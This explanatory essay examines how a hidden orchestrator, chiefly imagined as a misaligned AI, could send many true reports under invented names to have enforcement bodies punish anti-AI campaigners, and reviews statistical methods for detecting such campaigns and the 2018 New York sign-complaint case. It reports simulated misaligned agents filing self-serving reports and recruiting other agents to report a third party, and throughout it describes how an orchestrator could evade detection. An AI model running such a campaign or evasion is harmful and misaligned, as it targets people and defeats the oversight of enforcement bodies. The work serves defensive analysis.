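# Tracing a hidden common source behind many true reports

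## The problem: true reports, separate names, one sender

Enforcement bodies, such as police forces, regulators, courts and online platforms, can investigate violations and penalise offenders. They learn of many violations through reports, which may be complaints, tips or denunciations. People often have private reasons for reporting, and enforcement bodies accept this because an inspector can check whether a report is true. A different problem arises when one party sends many true reports under many names to hurt people it has picked.

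In an invented example, thirty people in one state campaign for legal limits on AI. One has hung a sign without a licence, another has filed a charity's accounts eleven days late, and the rest have committed similarly minor breaches. Over a single spring, the responsible offices receive thirty reports, one about each campaigner, each filed under a different name. Inspectors confirm all thirty breaches. The campaigners pay fines, answer letters and hire lawyers, and a few give up campaigning. A single party, the orchestrator, searched the records, found the breaches and arranged every report. The thirty reports have a common origin because they all exist as a result of the orchestrator's work.

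The orchestrator could be a rival, a company or a neighbour with a grudge. The main concern here is a misaligned AI system, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, when the campaigners stand in its way. As of December 2026, no published case shows an AI system running such a scheme. Most of the evidence on what one would look like, and on what an authority could do about it, comes from campaigns that people ran.

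### Borrowing the power to punish

An AI system cannot itself fine anyone or revoke a permit, but an enforcement body may well do so after a stranger reports a breach, provided the report checks out. The sender's main work is finding breaches, which for minor rules mostly means comparing public records with public photographs and deadlines. Software can do this for thirty people or thirty thousand. True reports serve the sender better because an inspector who checks one confirms it, while a false report may fail inspection and expose the sender to a penalty.

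The historian Sheila Fitzpatrick, in *A Little Swine*, describes denunciation as one citizen telling the authorities about another's wrongdoing and calling, openly or by implication, for punishment. The Roman Empire and Restoration England paid for denunciations, and Muscovite Russia made them a duty. French distinguishes public-spirited denunciation (*dénonciation*) from the sordid kind (*délation*). Timothy Garton Ash's *Comparative Horrors*, drawing on the work of the historian Colin Lucas, recounts that the revolutionaries of 1789 took this distinction seriously but still received many self-interested denunciations. Fitzpatrick also cites the sociologist Jan Gross's idea that denunciation "privatised" the totalitarian state, because anyone with a grievance could use its coercive power.

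The sociologist Patrick Bergemann's *Denunciation and Social Control* (2017) reviewed the research on why people denounce others and found that self-interest was the most common explanation. It cites a survey of modern Europe by Fitzpatrick and her fellow historian Robert Gellately, who found few denunciations that seemed to come from real ideological fervour. Bergemann argues that when the authorities neither threaten nor reward people, they denounce those they dislike or compete with. The authorities still benefit, because a true denunciation lets them punish a real offence whatever the denouncer's motive. An orchestrator would also be relying on the authorities to act on true reports regardless of the motive behind them.

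This also happens outside dictatorships. Bergemann cites studies in which citizens set off 70, 80 and even 90 percent of police mobilisations. Fitzpatrick quotes Gellately's point that an American denounced by a neighbour still has a lawyer, due process and a trial. That is a real difference, but those protections help someone who faces a false charge much more than someone who really did file late.

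### What researchers have seen AI systems do

In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, the closest published work, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) put language-model agents into three simulated settings (social media marketing, competing chatbot services, and a shared fishery), gave them rules, and let them report each other for violations. In the basic version, any report removed its target from the game. Half the agents were bad actors. In one set of runs, the researchers created these by training a model on insecure code and bad advice, which had no connection to reporting. Such training tends to make a model misbehave more widely.

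In the marketing and chatbot settings, these agents filed a much larger share of false reports than the well-behaved ones. One wrote in its reasoning that it is "always good to eliminate competition". In the fishery, their reports were mostly accurate, because overfishing reduces everyone's catch and reporting it truthfully was also profitable. Agents that the researchers had simply told to win at all costs filed many false reports in the fishery too. As in the scenario, the misaligned agents in the fishery made valid reports that served their own interest. But each agent reported under its own identity, and removing an overfisher also helped the honest agents.

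The better remedies in the same study give each reporter a reliability score, but this does not penalise an orchestrator that sends only true reports. In the simpler version the score is (2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *f*), where *v* counts the reports that a checker confirmed and *f* the reports it rejected. A newcomer starts at 2/3, and one report from a newcomer is enough to trigger a check. False reports lower the score, and in the refined version each lowers it by more than the one before. After ten confirmed reports under one name, the orchestrator would score 12/13, or about 0.92, and rank among the most reliable reporters. If it used ten fresh names instead, each would start at 2/3 and its report would still trigger a check.

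*I must delete the evidence* (2026), a paper on AI agents that cover up crimes, describes two earlier tests by the evaluation group Apollo and OpenAI of whether a model would secretly pass evidence of illegal activity to Chinese or American authorities. It notes that the testers did not specify the right behaviour. That is understandable, since a single true report to the police may be exactly what one would want. The tests are only indirectly relevant here, because neither involved choosing targets or inventing senders.

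AI politics has also produced a complaint made openly. According to SFist's *East Bay Man Scraps Ballot Measures Due to Pressure From OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI asked California's Fair Political Practices Commission to investigate the tech-industry connections of Alexander Oldham, the author of two ballot measures on AI oversight. Oldham, who denied having tech-industry backing, withdrew the measures and blamed "threats and intimidation from primarily OpenAI". Because OpenAI complained under its own name, the commission knew who was asking and could allow for the company's interest in the answer. It would not have known this if the complaint had arrived under thirty invented names.

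### What independence is worth

Two reports are independent if, given the facts reported, one report does not change the probability of the other. If two strangers each see smoke and call the fire brigade, their reports are independent because the fire accounts for both calls. When an orchestrator is behind the reports, one report makes the next far more likely for a reason unrelated to the breaches.

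A claim is more likely to be true when several people report it independently. If five strangers separately say that a factory dumps waste at night, the claim is false only if all five are independently lying or mistaken. Independent reports also suggest that a concern is widespread, because five people who take the trouble to write probably represent many others who mind but haven't written.

Once the inspector has photographed the unlicensed sign, the office no longer needs the number of complaints as evidence that the reports are true. But the impression of broad concern still influences what the office does. Suppose it can manage forty inspections a month and has several thousand unlicensed signs in its area. Going where the complaints are is a reasonable way to choose. If one resident sends thirty complaints under separate names, the office may mistake them for widespread concern and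 send its inspectors to that district. The result resembles selective enforcement, which means applying a valid rule to some violators and not to others for an improper reason. Here, though, the officials act in good faith, and the improper reason is that of a sender they don't know about.

### The traces that remain

False reports from a shared source tend to share its mistakes. A teacher who finds the same peculiar wrong answers on two exam papers has reason to suspect copying, because there are many ways to be wrong and two pupils seldom hit on the same ones by chance. Matching correct answers give no reason for suspicion, since everyone who studied would give them. Thirty reports that all misquote a licence number in the same place probably go back to one file. Thirty accurate reports contain no such clue, because the facts fully explain why they agree, whether one person wrote them or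 thirty. An investigator therefore has to look for evidence of a shared source outside the facts reported.

The most direct evidence of a common source is provenance metadata, the records of how a report was made and sent, such as the time, network address, account, device and payment. Japanese officials have used network addresses to block submissions to a public consultation, according to *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026), a study of AI-driven surges in requests to governments. But an office that takes anonymous tips may not have such records, and a careful sender can use a separate account and connection for every name.

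Wording can also link reports. Some are near-duplicates, while others share only habits of phrasing and punctuation, from which stylometry tries to infer authorship. A language model can write thirty complaints in thirty styles, which weakens both near-duplicate matching and stylometry. Official forms weaken them further. Schmitz and colleagues observe that when a form has only short fields, submissions made with an AI agent's help may look identical to human ones.

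Timing suggests a common source if reports come in bursts, at suspiciously even intervals, or always a few days after the target has spoken in public. But a newspaper article can set off a burst of reports from people who don't know each other, and a patient orchestrator can spread reports over a year.

The choice of targets is harder to disguise. Targeting correlation measures how much more common a trait, such as opposing AI, is among the people reported than among others with the same violation. If one in a hundred owners of unlicensed signs campaigns about AI, thirty reports that all name campaigners are not a coincidence. But if the only unlicensed signs in town are campaign signs, any reports about unlicensed signs would name only campaigners. An orchestrator can vary its names, prose and schedule, but it cannot spare its targets without giving up the purpose of the scheme. It can report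 bystanders as cover, though this takes more work and creates more chances of a slip. It can also divide the reports among a dozen offices, so that none of them sees more than two or three.

Bergemann inferred denouncers' motives from whom they accused, without knowing which accusations were true. He studied 554 denunciations to the Spanish Inquisition in the diocese of Soria between 1486 and 1502, setting aside 86 by Jewish denouncers. The outcomes of the cases are unknown. Until 1500, the inquisitors promised leniency to people who came forward within a set period and told all they knew, including about others' offences. After they stopped, the share of denouncers who named someone from their own village rose from 48 to 63 percent, and the share of denunciations against people already dead fell from 25 to 5 percent. Both changes are consistent with people pursuing local quarrels, because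 denouncing the dead would seldom settle a quarrel.

Quarrels of that kind are personal and scattered, so thirty of them should involve targets with little in common. When the targets do share a trait, a single sender may have chosen them all, or thirty people may separately dislike the same movement. A trait shared by the targets is therefore good evidence of a shared aim, but an investigator also needs metadata, wording or timing to show that the reports came from a single sender.

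### Four situations that look alike

One orchestrator using many names can produce a pile of similar reports, but in most offices that is probably not the likeliest explanation. A single prolific complainant can produce the same pile. Schmitz and colleagues mention "vexatious litigants", who have the right to file each of their meritless claims but together overwhelm a court. A resident with a camera who reports every breach on the way to work does something similar with true reports. If the office accepts anonymous tips, these reports will seem to come from many people. An analyst who concludes that one person sent them all will be right, but it would be a mistake to infer a plot, because the targets lie along the resident's route and have no cause in common.

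In an open campaign, an organisation publishes a template and asks its members to send it, and hundreds do so in the same week. The reports are nearly identical, and by the definition above they are not independent, since the appeal made each of them likelier. They are still some evidence of public concern, because hundreds of real people chose to send them, and anyone can look up who organised the campaign. Claims management companies have long done something similar commercially, submitting templated claims in bulk for delayed flights, among other things.

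Strangers who use the same AI assistant are the newest group that can look like a single sender. Thomas (2026), in *AI-assisted emails to council adding to ‘volume and complexity’ of staff workload*, describes a growing "wave" of AI-assisted comments and complaints to Newport City Council in Wales. Schmitz and colleagues collected 84 surges in demand, across 11 jurisdictions, that officials or reputable outside sources attributed to AI. Ten concerned regulatory complaints. Most of the 84 involved ordinary users acting in good faith, and a few involved organised campaigns, such as mass challenges to voter registrations. The collection cannot show how common either kind is, because it includes only surges that someone publicly attributed to AI. It does show why similar wording has become weak evidence of a single sender. Complaints drafted by one model may share turns of phrase, and a test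 for a single author may detect the model. Complaints from unrelated people should still be spread across unrelated accounts, addresses and targets.

These situations can also combine. An assistant with many users could steer some of them towards reporting particular people. The senders would be real people using their own accounts and internet connections, and the common source would be the assistant's advice, so metadata would be nearly useless for tracing it. No published case shows this either, though Ye and Steinhardt recorded rare instances of misaligned agents asking other agents to file reports against a third party.

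Every case of suspected orchestration therefore raises two questions, and answering yes to one does not settle the other. The first is whether anyone could show the common origin using records that somebody holds. The second is whether anyone could then act on it, when all thirty breaches are real.

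## Statistical tests for a shared source when every report is true

Several groups of researchers have built statistical tests relevant to the first of these questions, whether anyone could show a common origin. They built the tests for other purposes, such as finding websites that copy from each other or social media accounts run by a single government, and none studied complaints to an enforcement body. The examples below about signs and campaigners apply their methods to invented figures.

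### Copying

In *Integrating Conflicting Data*, Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009) studied how to decide which values to believe when websites contradict each other. Counting votes fails if several sites have copied the same mistake, so their method estimates the probability that two sources took part of their data from a common source, either one of the two or a third.

In the basic model, an independent source gets a fact wrong with probability *e*, and the *n* possible wrong answers are equally likely. A source that copies takes each value from the other source with probability *c* and otherwise finds the value for itself. When both sources give a value for the same fact, there are three possible outcomes.

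| Outcome | Probability if independent | Probability if one copies | Ratio for *e* = 0.01, *n* = 100, *c* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same true value | (1 − *e*)² | (1 − *e*)*c* + (1 − *e*)²(1 − *c*) | about 1.008 |
| Same false value | *e*²/*n* | *ec* + (*e*²/*n*)(1 − *c*) | about 8,000 |
| Different values | 1 − (1 − *e*)² − *e*²/*n* | the same, times (1 − *c*) | 0.2 |

As with the two exam papers, a shared error is rare unless somebody copied. The last column is the likelihood ratio, the third column divided by the second. It measures how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other.

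Likelihood ratios for separate facts multiply. One shared error multiplies the odds of copying by about 8,000, while one shared truth multiplies them by 1.008, so it takes roughly 1,100 shared truths to match the effect of one shared error. Thirty shared truths raise the odds by only 27 percent, and one disagreement cancels the effect of 200. A shared truth is weaker evidence of copying when the error rate is lower. If nobody ever made mistakes, the ratio for a shared truth would be exactly 1, and agreement would not be evidence for or against copying.

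The odds also depend on the base rate, which is how common copying is before anyone looks at the evidence. For online bookshops, Dong and colleagues began with a probability of 0.2 that two shops were dependent, and found that other values between 0.05 and 0.5 made little difference. A complaints office should probably start much lower. If one pair of complainants in 10,000 has a common orchestrator, a single shared error raises the probability that a given pair has one to about 44 percent, while thirty shared truths raise it only to about one in 8,000.

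A small example in the same paper shows that agreement between sources is weaker evidence of dependence when the values they share are true. Five sources list the employers of five researchers. The first source is right about everyone, and the fourth and fifth have copied from the third, adding some errors of their own. A simple vote gives the wrong employer for three of the five researchers. Before the paper's algorithm has estimated which values are true, it gives a probability of 0.87 that the first two sources, which agree on three employers, are dependent. Once it has worked out the likely true values, all three shared values prove correct and the probability falls to 0.18. The probabilities of dependence among the three sources that share false values stay high.

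Even a shared error can mislead if it is a common one. Suppose an official register has a misprint, so that half of all people who get a licence number wrong get it wrong in the same way. With the figures above, a match on that particular error has a likelihood ratio of about 160 instead of 8,000. Dong and colleagues allow for this in an extended model that gives common errors less weight.

Deliberate deceivers can also hide by copying less. In one simulation, a group of falsifiers tried to establish one false value against 25 other sources. The group needed around 500 members to succeed when they copied 80 percent of their remaining data from their ringleader, but only six when they copied half and filled in the rest at random, because they then looked independent.

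In the case of the thirty campaigners, each report is about a different person, so no two reports give a value for the same fact and the likelihood ratio stays at 1. The copying test needs senders whose reports overlap, for instance ten senders who each report several people, some of whom other senders also report.

### What a sender covers

Overlap between senders can itself be evidence of copying. In *Global Detection of Complex Copying Relationships Between Sources*, Dong, Berti-Equille and colleagues (2010) extended the earlier method with two clues: which items a source covers and how it formats them. The chance that an independent source lists an item depends on how much the source lists overall and on how many other sources list that item. If two small bookshops both list a title that hardly anyone else stocks, that is evidence of copying, even when both describe the book correctly.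 Writing authors' names in the same unusual way is also evidence.

Formatting can help trace complaints to a shared source only if the office lets people choose their own format. Coverage, meaning which signs each person reports, is more useful for true reports. The facts explain why two accurate reports about the same sign agree, but not why both senders picked that sign out of 2,000. Suppose two people each accurately report ten unlicensed signs, chosen independently and at random from the 2,000 in town. On average, they would have 0.05 signs in common (10 × 10 / 2,000). The probability that they share three or more is about one in 94,000.

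The pattern of the overlap also matters. The 2010 paper compares two invented pairs of sources, each agreeing on 12 of 20 details spread over five records. In the first pair the agreements are scattered. In the second they fill three complete records, and the other two records differ throughout. When the model allows for the fact that copiers usually take whole records, the likelihood ratio is 1.37 for the first pair and 188 for the second. Two complainants whose files match completely on three people and differ on two others would deserve more attention than two whose files are vaguely similar throughout.

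All this assumes that a passer-by was equally likely to notice each sign, which is seldom true. *How null-model constraints affect statistical validation in projected bipartite networks* (Catalano and Mantegna, 2026) compares tests for whether two things share more than chance would predict, and measures the errors this assumption can cause. One dataset records which gene families occur in which organisms, and some families are far more widespread than others. A test that ignored this difference flagged 2,067 pairs of organisms as unusually similar. A test that held each family's prevalence at its actual level confirmed only 882 of them, so by that standard the other 1,185 were false links. In a dataset of recipes with nearly equal numbers of ingredients, the simpler test produced no false links but missed 80 of 373 real ones.

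They also give an approximate correction for sparse data, which multiplies the expected overlap by 1 + ρ, where ρ is the variance in how often items get picked divided by the square of the mean. If a tenth of the signs stand on busy roads and are ten times as likely as the others to draw a complaint, ρ is about 2 and the expected overlap triples. An office could estimate ρ from its old complaints, provided the orchestrator did not send many of them.

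Dong and colleagues tested copying detection on weather reports from 18 websites. They compiled a list of 14 copying relationships, partly from the sites' statements about their suppliers and partly by inspecting the data themselves. The full method found 11 of the 14 and raised three false alarms, so precision (the share of flagged pairs that were right) and recall (the share of real pairs that it found) were both 0.79. These figures are for direct copying only. The 2009 method did worse on the same data, but all six of its false alarms were pairs connected indirectly, through a third site. Such false alarms would be useful to an investigator looking for an orchestrator, because two names that draw on one hidden list are connected in the same way.

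An orchestrator can avoid overlap by giving each name different people to report. The 2010 method does not count sources that complement each other as copiers, so it would miss this arrangement. The lack of duplicates among thirty reports would not reveal it either, because thirty people each picking one of 2,000 violators at random would produce only about 0.2 duplicate pairs on average.

A lack of duplicate reports could reveal a bigger campaign. If 300 independent people each reported one violator at random, about 22 pairs of reports would name the same violator, and the probability of no duplicates would be below one in ten billion. This test works only if the office keeps duplicate complaints and people can still complain about a sign after someone else has. An orchestrator that anticipated the test could easily add a few duplicates.

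### Who the targets are

Targeting correlation concerns only what the reported people have in common, so it does not depend on overlap between senders. Suppose 2,000 people have committed the same violation and 100 of them publicly oppose AI. Complainants report 40 of the 2,000, and 12 of those 40 are opponents. Random reporting would include 2 opponents on average.

The exact probability comes from the hypergeometric distribution, which describes drawing without replacement from a finite group. Catalano and Mantegna use it for their simplest test. The probability of drawing exactly *x* opponents is

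C(100, *x*) × C(1,900, 40 − *x*) / C(2,000, 40)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. Adding this up for every *x* from 12 to 40 gives about 0.00000022, or one in 4.5 million. Chance alone is a very poor explanation.

Ordinary complaints can hide such a signal. Suppose other complainants, who neither know nor care about anyone's views on AI, report a further 400 violators, of whom 20 are opponents, roughly what chance would give. The office now has 440 reported people and 32 opponents, against an expected 22. The probability of 32 or more is about 1.1 percent. If only 18 of the 400 had been opponents, it would be 3.5 percent. The orchestrator has done the same thing in both cases, but the excess of ten opponents is now mixed with the random variation in a much larger group. An analyst could recover the signal by testing a smaller group, such as reports from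 accounts less than a week old, if there is some reason to single out that group before looking at its targets.

The calculation depends on there being 2,000 violators, 100 of them opponents, but enforcement bodies usually know only whom people have reported. To estimate both numbers, an office would have to inspect a random sample of signs or filings and find out the views of the people responsible for the violations. Guesswork is a poor substitute, because an error in either number changes the result. If 300 of the 2,000 violators were opponents, perhaps because campaigners put up a lot of signs, chance would predict 6 opponents among the original 40. Twelve or more would turn up about once in ninety times without an orchestrator.

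Opponents may also be easier to notice. A neighbour who looks at the placard in an opponent's garden, for example, may see the unlicensed sign beside it, and giving speeches also draws attention. If complainants are three times as likely to notice an opponent's violation as anyone else's, the probability of 12 or more opponents among 40 rises from one in 4.5 million to a few in a thousand. The test should therefore compare opponents with equally visible violators who hold other views, such as people who campaign about parking.

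Choosing the trait after reading the reports can also mislead an analyst. Any forty people will have something in common, and an analyst who notices that many of them keep bees can calculate a very low probability of that happening by chance. If someone tests 200 traits unrelated to the reports and counts any probability below 1 percent as a discovery, there is an 87 percent chance of at least one false discovery. (This treats the traits as independent, which they never quite are.) The Bonferroni correction, used by Catalano, Mantegna and other researchers discussed below, divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. For 200 traits and an overall error rate of 5 percent, the threshold becomes 0.025 percent. The original 12 of 40 easily meets this threshold, but the diluted 32 of 440 does not.

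The correction covers only the traits the analyst remembers trying, and people discard ideas without counting them. It is safer to name the trait first and then test it on reports that arrive later. For example, an office that suspects in the spring that somebody is targeting opponents of AI could write down the suspicion and check whether the summer's complaints support it.

With very large numbers the opposite problem appears, and even trivial differences become statistically significant. If opponents make up 5 percent of violators but 6 percent of 10,000 reported people, chance alone would produce an excess that large only a few times in a million, yet the excess is small and could have many ordinary causes. Ichikawa, Sugano and colleagues (2026), in *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential*, dealt with this problem when they looked for accounts on the platform X that promoted a large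 group of Chinese-language spam accounts. They compared how often each account reposted the spam with the base rate for ordinary accounts, then applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the accounts flagged. They also required that more than half of an account's reposts come from the spam group. An office could likewise require a large excess before acting.

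Even a result that passes all these checks shows only that something selected the targets. A dozen strangers who dislike the campaign could produce the same twelve in forty as one orchestrator, and so could an official who passed on some complaints and dropped others before the analyst saw them. Refining the arithmetic cannot distinguish these cases. The result also doesn't settle any legal question, because courts require more than a skewed list to find that enforcement was selective, as the deportation case *AAUP v. Rubio*, discussed later, illustrates.

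### Accounts that act together

To tell whether a single source selected the reports, an investigator has to look at the senders. The largest body of research on this concerns social media, where governments have run networks of accounts that pose as unconnected people. Platforms have published lists of accounts they attribute to particular operations, so researchers can test their methods against them. A complaints office has no such lists. But the lists are only as reliable as the platforms' own investigations.

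Similarity between accounts is common, and it is hard to interpret without a comparison group. *Beyond Interaction Patterns* (Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues, 2025) re-examined an earlier claim that thirteen states had coordinated their influence campaigns on Twitter. Unlike the earlier study, it compared the campaigns with ordinary users who discussed the same topics in the same period. On the raw counts, some pairs of campaigns seemed connected, such as those of Egypt and the United Arab Emirates with Qatar's, but ordinary users behaved in much the same way. Across 197 tests, the researchers found no statistically significant link between any two states. For the Qatari pairing, the probability of a result at least that strong without coordination was 0.49 for retweets and 0.44 for replies.

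If thirty complainants all write in the week after a council meeting, the office should make the same comparison by checking how many people complained about other things that week.

The more two accounts post, the more they overlap, even without a common source. Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, built a test that allows for this. It shuffles the record of who shared what, keeping each account as active and each item about as popular as before, and then measures how similar two accounts would be by chance. In data from a Cuban operation, two pairs of accounts had almost the same hashtag similarity, about 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. This would happen by chance less than one time in a hundred for the less active pair, but more than nine times in ten for the more active pair. A complaints office would have the same problem with two residents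 who report everything they see.

Silva and colleagues tested eight versions of the method on nine operations. They scored each version by how often it ranked a random account from the operation as more suspicious than a random ordinary account, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The best version averaged about 0.75, but its scores ranged from almost 1.0 for a Venezuelan operation to 0.34 for one of the Iranian ones, where it usually ranked the ordinary account as more suspicious. Silva and colleagues note that their chance model leaves out topics and communities, so accounts with the same interests may look coordinated. For example, this could happen with people who all dislike AI campaigners.

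These scores also leave out accounts with little activity. The researchers scored an account only if it had at least ten posts of a given kind and had shared at least ten different items that other accounts also used. In one Chinese operation, only 124 of 699 accounts qualified. A name used to file a single complaint would be excluded.

In *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* (2026), Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä asked how large and how closely synchronised a group must be to be detectable. They looked at seven kinds of shared action, such as reposting the same post, in 26 labelled operations. For each pair of accounts that had acted on the same item, they tested whether the timing was closer than chance would explain, using four models of chance. Two models preserve only the period during which people were active, one preserves each account's daily routine, and one preserves the burst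 of attention each item received.

The share of datasets in which detection should be easy in theory depended heavily on the model. It was 84 percent with the simplest model but only 36 percent with the model that allows for bursts of attention. The researchers' best recovery method had a median F1 score between 0.18 and 0.40, depending on the model. (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect.) Only the highest of these figures exceeded the best earlier method's 0.39. The researchers had also given their method the number of accounts to look for, which an investigator wouldn't know.

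Their most useful warning for an enforcement body is that in nearly every dataset, the algorithms found a group of accounts more closely connected than chance would allow, whether or not it was the actual operation. When the researchers pooled all seven kinds of action, the median share of flagged accounts that belonged to the operation was between 4 and 22 percent. If those accounts had been complainants, at least three quarters of the people under suspicion would typically have been innocent. An office that dismissed or investigated complaints on this basis would mostly be punishing ordinary people for complaining.

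Iannucci and colleagues show that, in principle, combining *M* independent kinds of evidence of equal strength lowers the signal needed for detection by a factor of √*M*, so four kinds would halve it. The gain was smaller in their data, mainly because most pairs of accounts had only one kind of action in common, and different parts of an operation did different things.

Their formulas also give a rough estimate for thirty names hidden among 10,000 complainants. The signal is the average amount by which pairs within the group are more synchronised than chance predicts, so 0 means no excess. Below about 0.63, no test is reliable, because the rates of false alarms and missed groups add up to at least 34 percent. The fast methods they analyse need a signal of about 3.45. In the real operations, the average signal ranged from 0.37 to 3.43, depending on the model of chance. A group of thirty with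 an average signal would therefore range from undetectable by any test to slightly too weak for the fast methods.

Crude senders are much easier to catch. Ichikawa and colleagues looked for accounts that mostly posted wording that several accounts had used and at least one of them had used more than once. They found 734,173 such accounts. The most frequent text appeared in 65.6 million posts, but only 2,327 of them were identical before the researchers removed emoji, links and spacing differences. X had suspended 97 percent of the accounts they found, compared with 22 percent in a sample of other Chinese-language accounts. X does not publish its reasons for suspending accounts, so the difference supports the method but does not measure its accuracy.

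Iannucci and colleagues suspect that the labelled operations are the clumsy ones, since platforms can only label what they have caught. An orchestrator that gives each of its thirty names one target and one report would leave even less evidence, because no two names would act on the same item and there would be no pair whose timing anyone could test. The office could treat "an opponent of AI" as the shared item, but that would only repeat the targeting test.

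## Anonymous complaints about shop signs in New York, 2017 to 2019

In 2018, anonymous callers reported hundreds of shops in New York City, most of them in Brooklyn, for hanging signs without a permit. Inspectors confirmed many of the violations. The calls came in clusters, as if somebody were working down a street. The city never found out who was making them, and it stopped the fines by suspending the rule.

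### The rule and the surge

A 1968 city law requires a permit for any shop sign larger than six square feet. According to *Hundreds of Complaints Flood In About New York Store Signs*, Pulse Uganda's reprint of a December 2018 New York Times report, the city requires permits because a badly attached sign may fall or block a fire escape. In July 2018, a sign fell off a dentist's office in Bay Ridge, Brooklyn, and slightly injured two women. Many shopkeepers had never heard of the rule, and some had inherited signs that were decades old.

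Anyone could report a sign anonymously by calling 311, the city's line for non-emergency complaints, and the Department of Buildings then had to investigate. Calls about signs began to rise around the end of 2017. In November 2018, callers made 234 complaints about signs in Brooklyn, up from 23 in November 2017.

The published totals for 2018 differ mostly because they stop at different dates. The Times gave about 1,900 in December. Brooklyn Paper's *Department of Buildings announces reforms to sign-permitting process* gave 1,890, which seems to be the same count unrounded, and 1,046 of those complaints (55 percent) concerned Brooklyn. In January 2019, CBS News' *City Council Approves Moratorium On Fines For Awnings And Signs* gave a round 2,000 for the whole year. That was roughly double the usual number, since the Department of Buildings typically received about 900 a year, according to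 CityLand's *City Council Passes New Legislation Halting Business Sign Violation Fees*. Complaints more than doubled in Queens but hardly changed in Manhattan or Staten Island.

The Department of Buildings would not have noticed the increase in sign complaints from its overall workload. It received 150,812 complaints of all kinds in the 2019 fiscal year, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the Department of Buildings’ Response and Follow-up to Complaints*, so an extra thousand about signs would have added less than one percent.

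Most press reports put the fines at between $6,000 and $15,000, but the actual cost varied. Bklyner's *Merchants Take Down Signs As Panic Over Fines Sweeps City* (2018) found that a judge had fined a Brooklyn delicatessen $625, not the $6,000 that had alarmed its neighbours. Under city law, the department could also charge a separate penalty for work without a permit, which may explain the difference. Some owners did pay the larger sum. A co-owner of a bookshop in Sunset Park told the Brooklyn Reporter that she had paid a $6,000 summons and then more than $3,700 to remove the sign.

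The complaints also hurt shops that nobody had reported, because their owners took down signs out of fear. On Jamaica Avenue in Queens, nearly 30 shops took down their signs after at least 12 businesses received a summons, according to CBS News' *Business Owners Fear City's Order To Take Down Signage*. Someone orchestrating reports could count on the same effect, since each confirmed report also frightens others in the target's position.

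### One caller or many

The best evidence for a common origin is that the complaints came in batches. On 26 November 2018, callers reported 25 businesses along two blocks of Eighth Avenue in Sunset Park, more than were reported in all of Brooklyn in November 2017. The office of Rafael Espinal, a city councilman, gave Bklyner a chart of 311 calls about awnings in Brooklyn and Queens that showed dozens of reports grouped close together in time, some about adjacent buildings. Twenty-five strangers are unlikely to have decided on the same day to complain about neighbouring signs, so one person, or a few working together, very probably made the calls in each large batch.

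It is much less certain that the same person was behind the batches in different neighbourhoods. Tests that compare senders need a record of who sent what, and these complaints were anonymous.

The most popular theory was that a sign installer was filing the complaints to get work. Espinal's legislative director told Bklyner that one sign company had accused a competitor of reporting every business on a street and then handing out flyers. Another councilman, Justin Brannan, said his constituents were getting mysterious phone calls warning them about their signs. In WNYC's *Bodegas Take Down Their Signs ... Just in Case* (2018), the sign hanger Jamie Mauceri, who had gone through the complaint data, also suspected a rival. An installer would have had a motive to report whole streets in several parts of the city. But much of the theory comes from people in the trade talking about their competitors,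 and nobody published a flyer or phone record to support it.

City permit records could have helped to test whether a sign company was behind the complaints. An applicant for a sign permit must be an architect, an engineer or, for certain business signs, a licensed sign hanger, according to *Accessory Business Signs*, a presentation for the department (Fortier 2020). Bklyner found only 43 licensed companies in the city. If one company had handled half the applications from the reported addresses and few elsewhere, it would have been an obvious suspect. But an honest installer could have found those customers through the 311 data that the city publishes, so an investigator would also have needed to know whether the company approached the shops before the complaints appeared.

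The rival explanations fit some of the calls. A neighbour with a grudge would normally report one shop, and a developer who wanted a tenant out would report the shops in one building, but neither would have much reason to report 25 businesses over two blocks. A busybody who disliked illegal signs might well do so. The only difference from a sign installer in the 311 data would be that most busybodies probably report shops close to home.

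Some Chinese and Yemeni owners wondered whether the caller had chosen them for the foreign languages on their signs. The targeting test could check this, but only with a count of unlicensed signs on comparable streets where the signs are in English. A caller who reports nearly every shop on a block has chosen the street rather than individual shops, so the languages on the signs may just be those of the neighbourhood.

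Espinal's office also believed that the department was sweeping whole streets for violations. The department denied this, but said that its inspectors typically looked into sign complaints when they were in the area on other business. That could explain why several shops on one street received summonses together, but it cannot explain the clusters in the 311 data, which record calls rather than inspections.

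Publicity may have prompted imitators. After Brannan spoke out about the issue, the small business his wife ran received a sign complaint, and he believed a political opponent had made the call. If he was right, that complaint came from a different source than the batches on Eighth Avenue.

Eight years after Jeans's *No one knows who is weaponizing the DOB against small businesses* (the DOB is the Department of Buildings), no public account names a caller. It is also unclear how many of the complaints were true. In the district that includes Sunset Park, 90 complaints led to 35 violations. Some of the other 55 may have concerned signs that the owners had already taken down, or signs that had permits all along, since someone can report a whole street without checking each permit.

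### The case for anonymous reporting

Brannan complained in the Brooklyn Reporter's *Pols back small businesses slammed by sign busts* (2018) that "anyone with a grudge can call 311 and cripple a small business". The department answered that it could not and should not ignore a report of a possibly illegal or unsafe condition because of the caller's supposed motive. Officials also defended anonymity, because tenants and others need to be able to report problems without fear of reprisal.

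Despite the shopkeepers' anger, there are two good reasons to accept complaints without asking who made them or why. A loose sign is equally dangerous whoever reports it, and an inspector can check it without knowing who called. Screening for motive would also exclude many of the people the system exists to serve. A tenant who reports a blocked exit may be in a bitter rent dispute with the landlord, and any test for grudges would reject the complaint.

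The fear of reprisal is realistic. Streetsblog NYC's *Toss Your Ghost Car Complaints Into the 311 Abyss* (2023) describes how police officers harassed New Yorkers who had complained through 311, including a Brooklyn resident who received death threats. The city's Department of Investigation corroborated the outlet's earlier reporting on this harassment.

A tenant mainly needs protection from the landlord, though, and the city can provide that while still keeping some record of the call. An office could record that one telephone had produced 25 complaints in an afternoon and keep the phone number secret from outsiders. Its staff would then know that the complaints came from one person's campaign and not from an angry neighbourhood. A careful organiser would avoid detection by using 25 telephones, however, and some frightened callers would not trust the promise of secrecy.

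### Suspending the rule

The New York City Council protected the shops without finding the caller. It passed *Local Law 28 of 2019* in January of that year, and the law took effect without the mayor's signature. For two years from 9 February 2019, the Department of Buildings could not issue violations for existing signs that advertised a business on the same premises. The halt did not cover signs that posed an imminent threat to health or safety, or signs that the buildings commissioner ruled ineligible.

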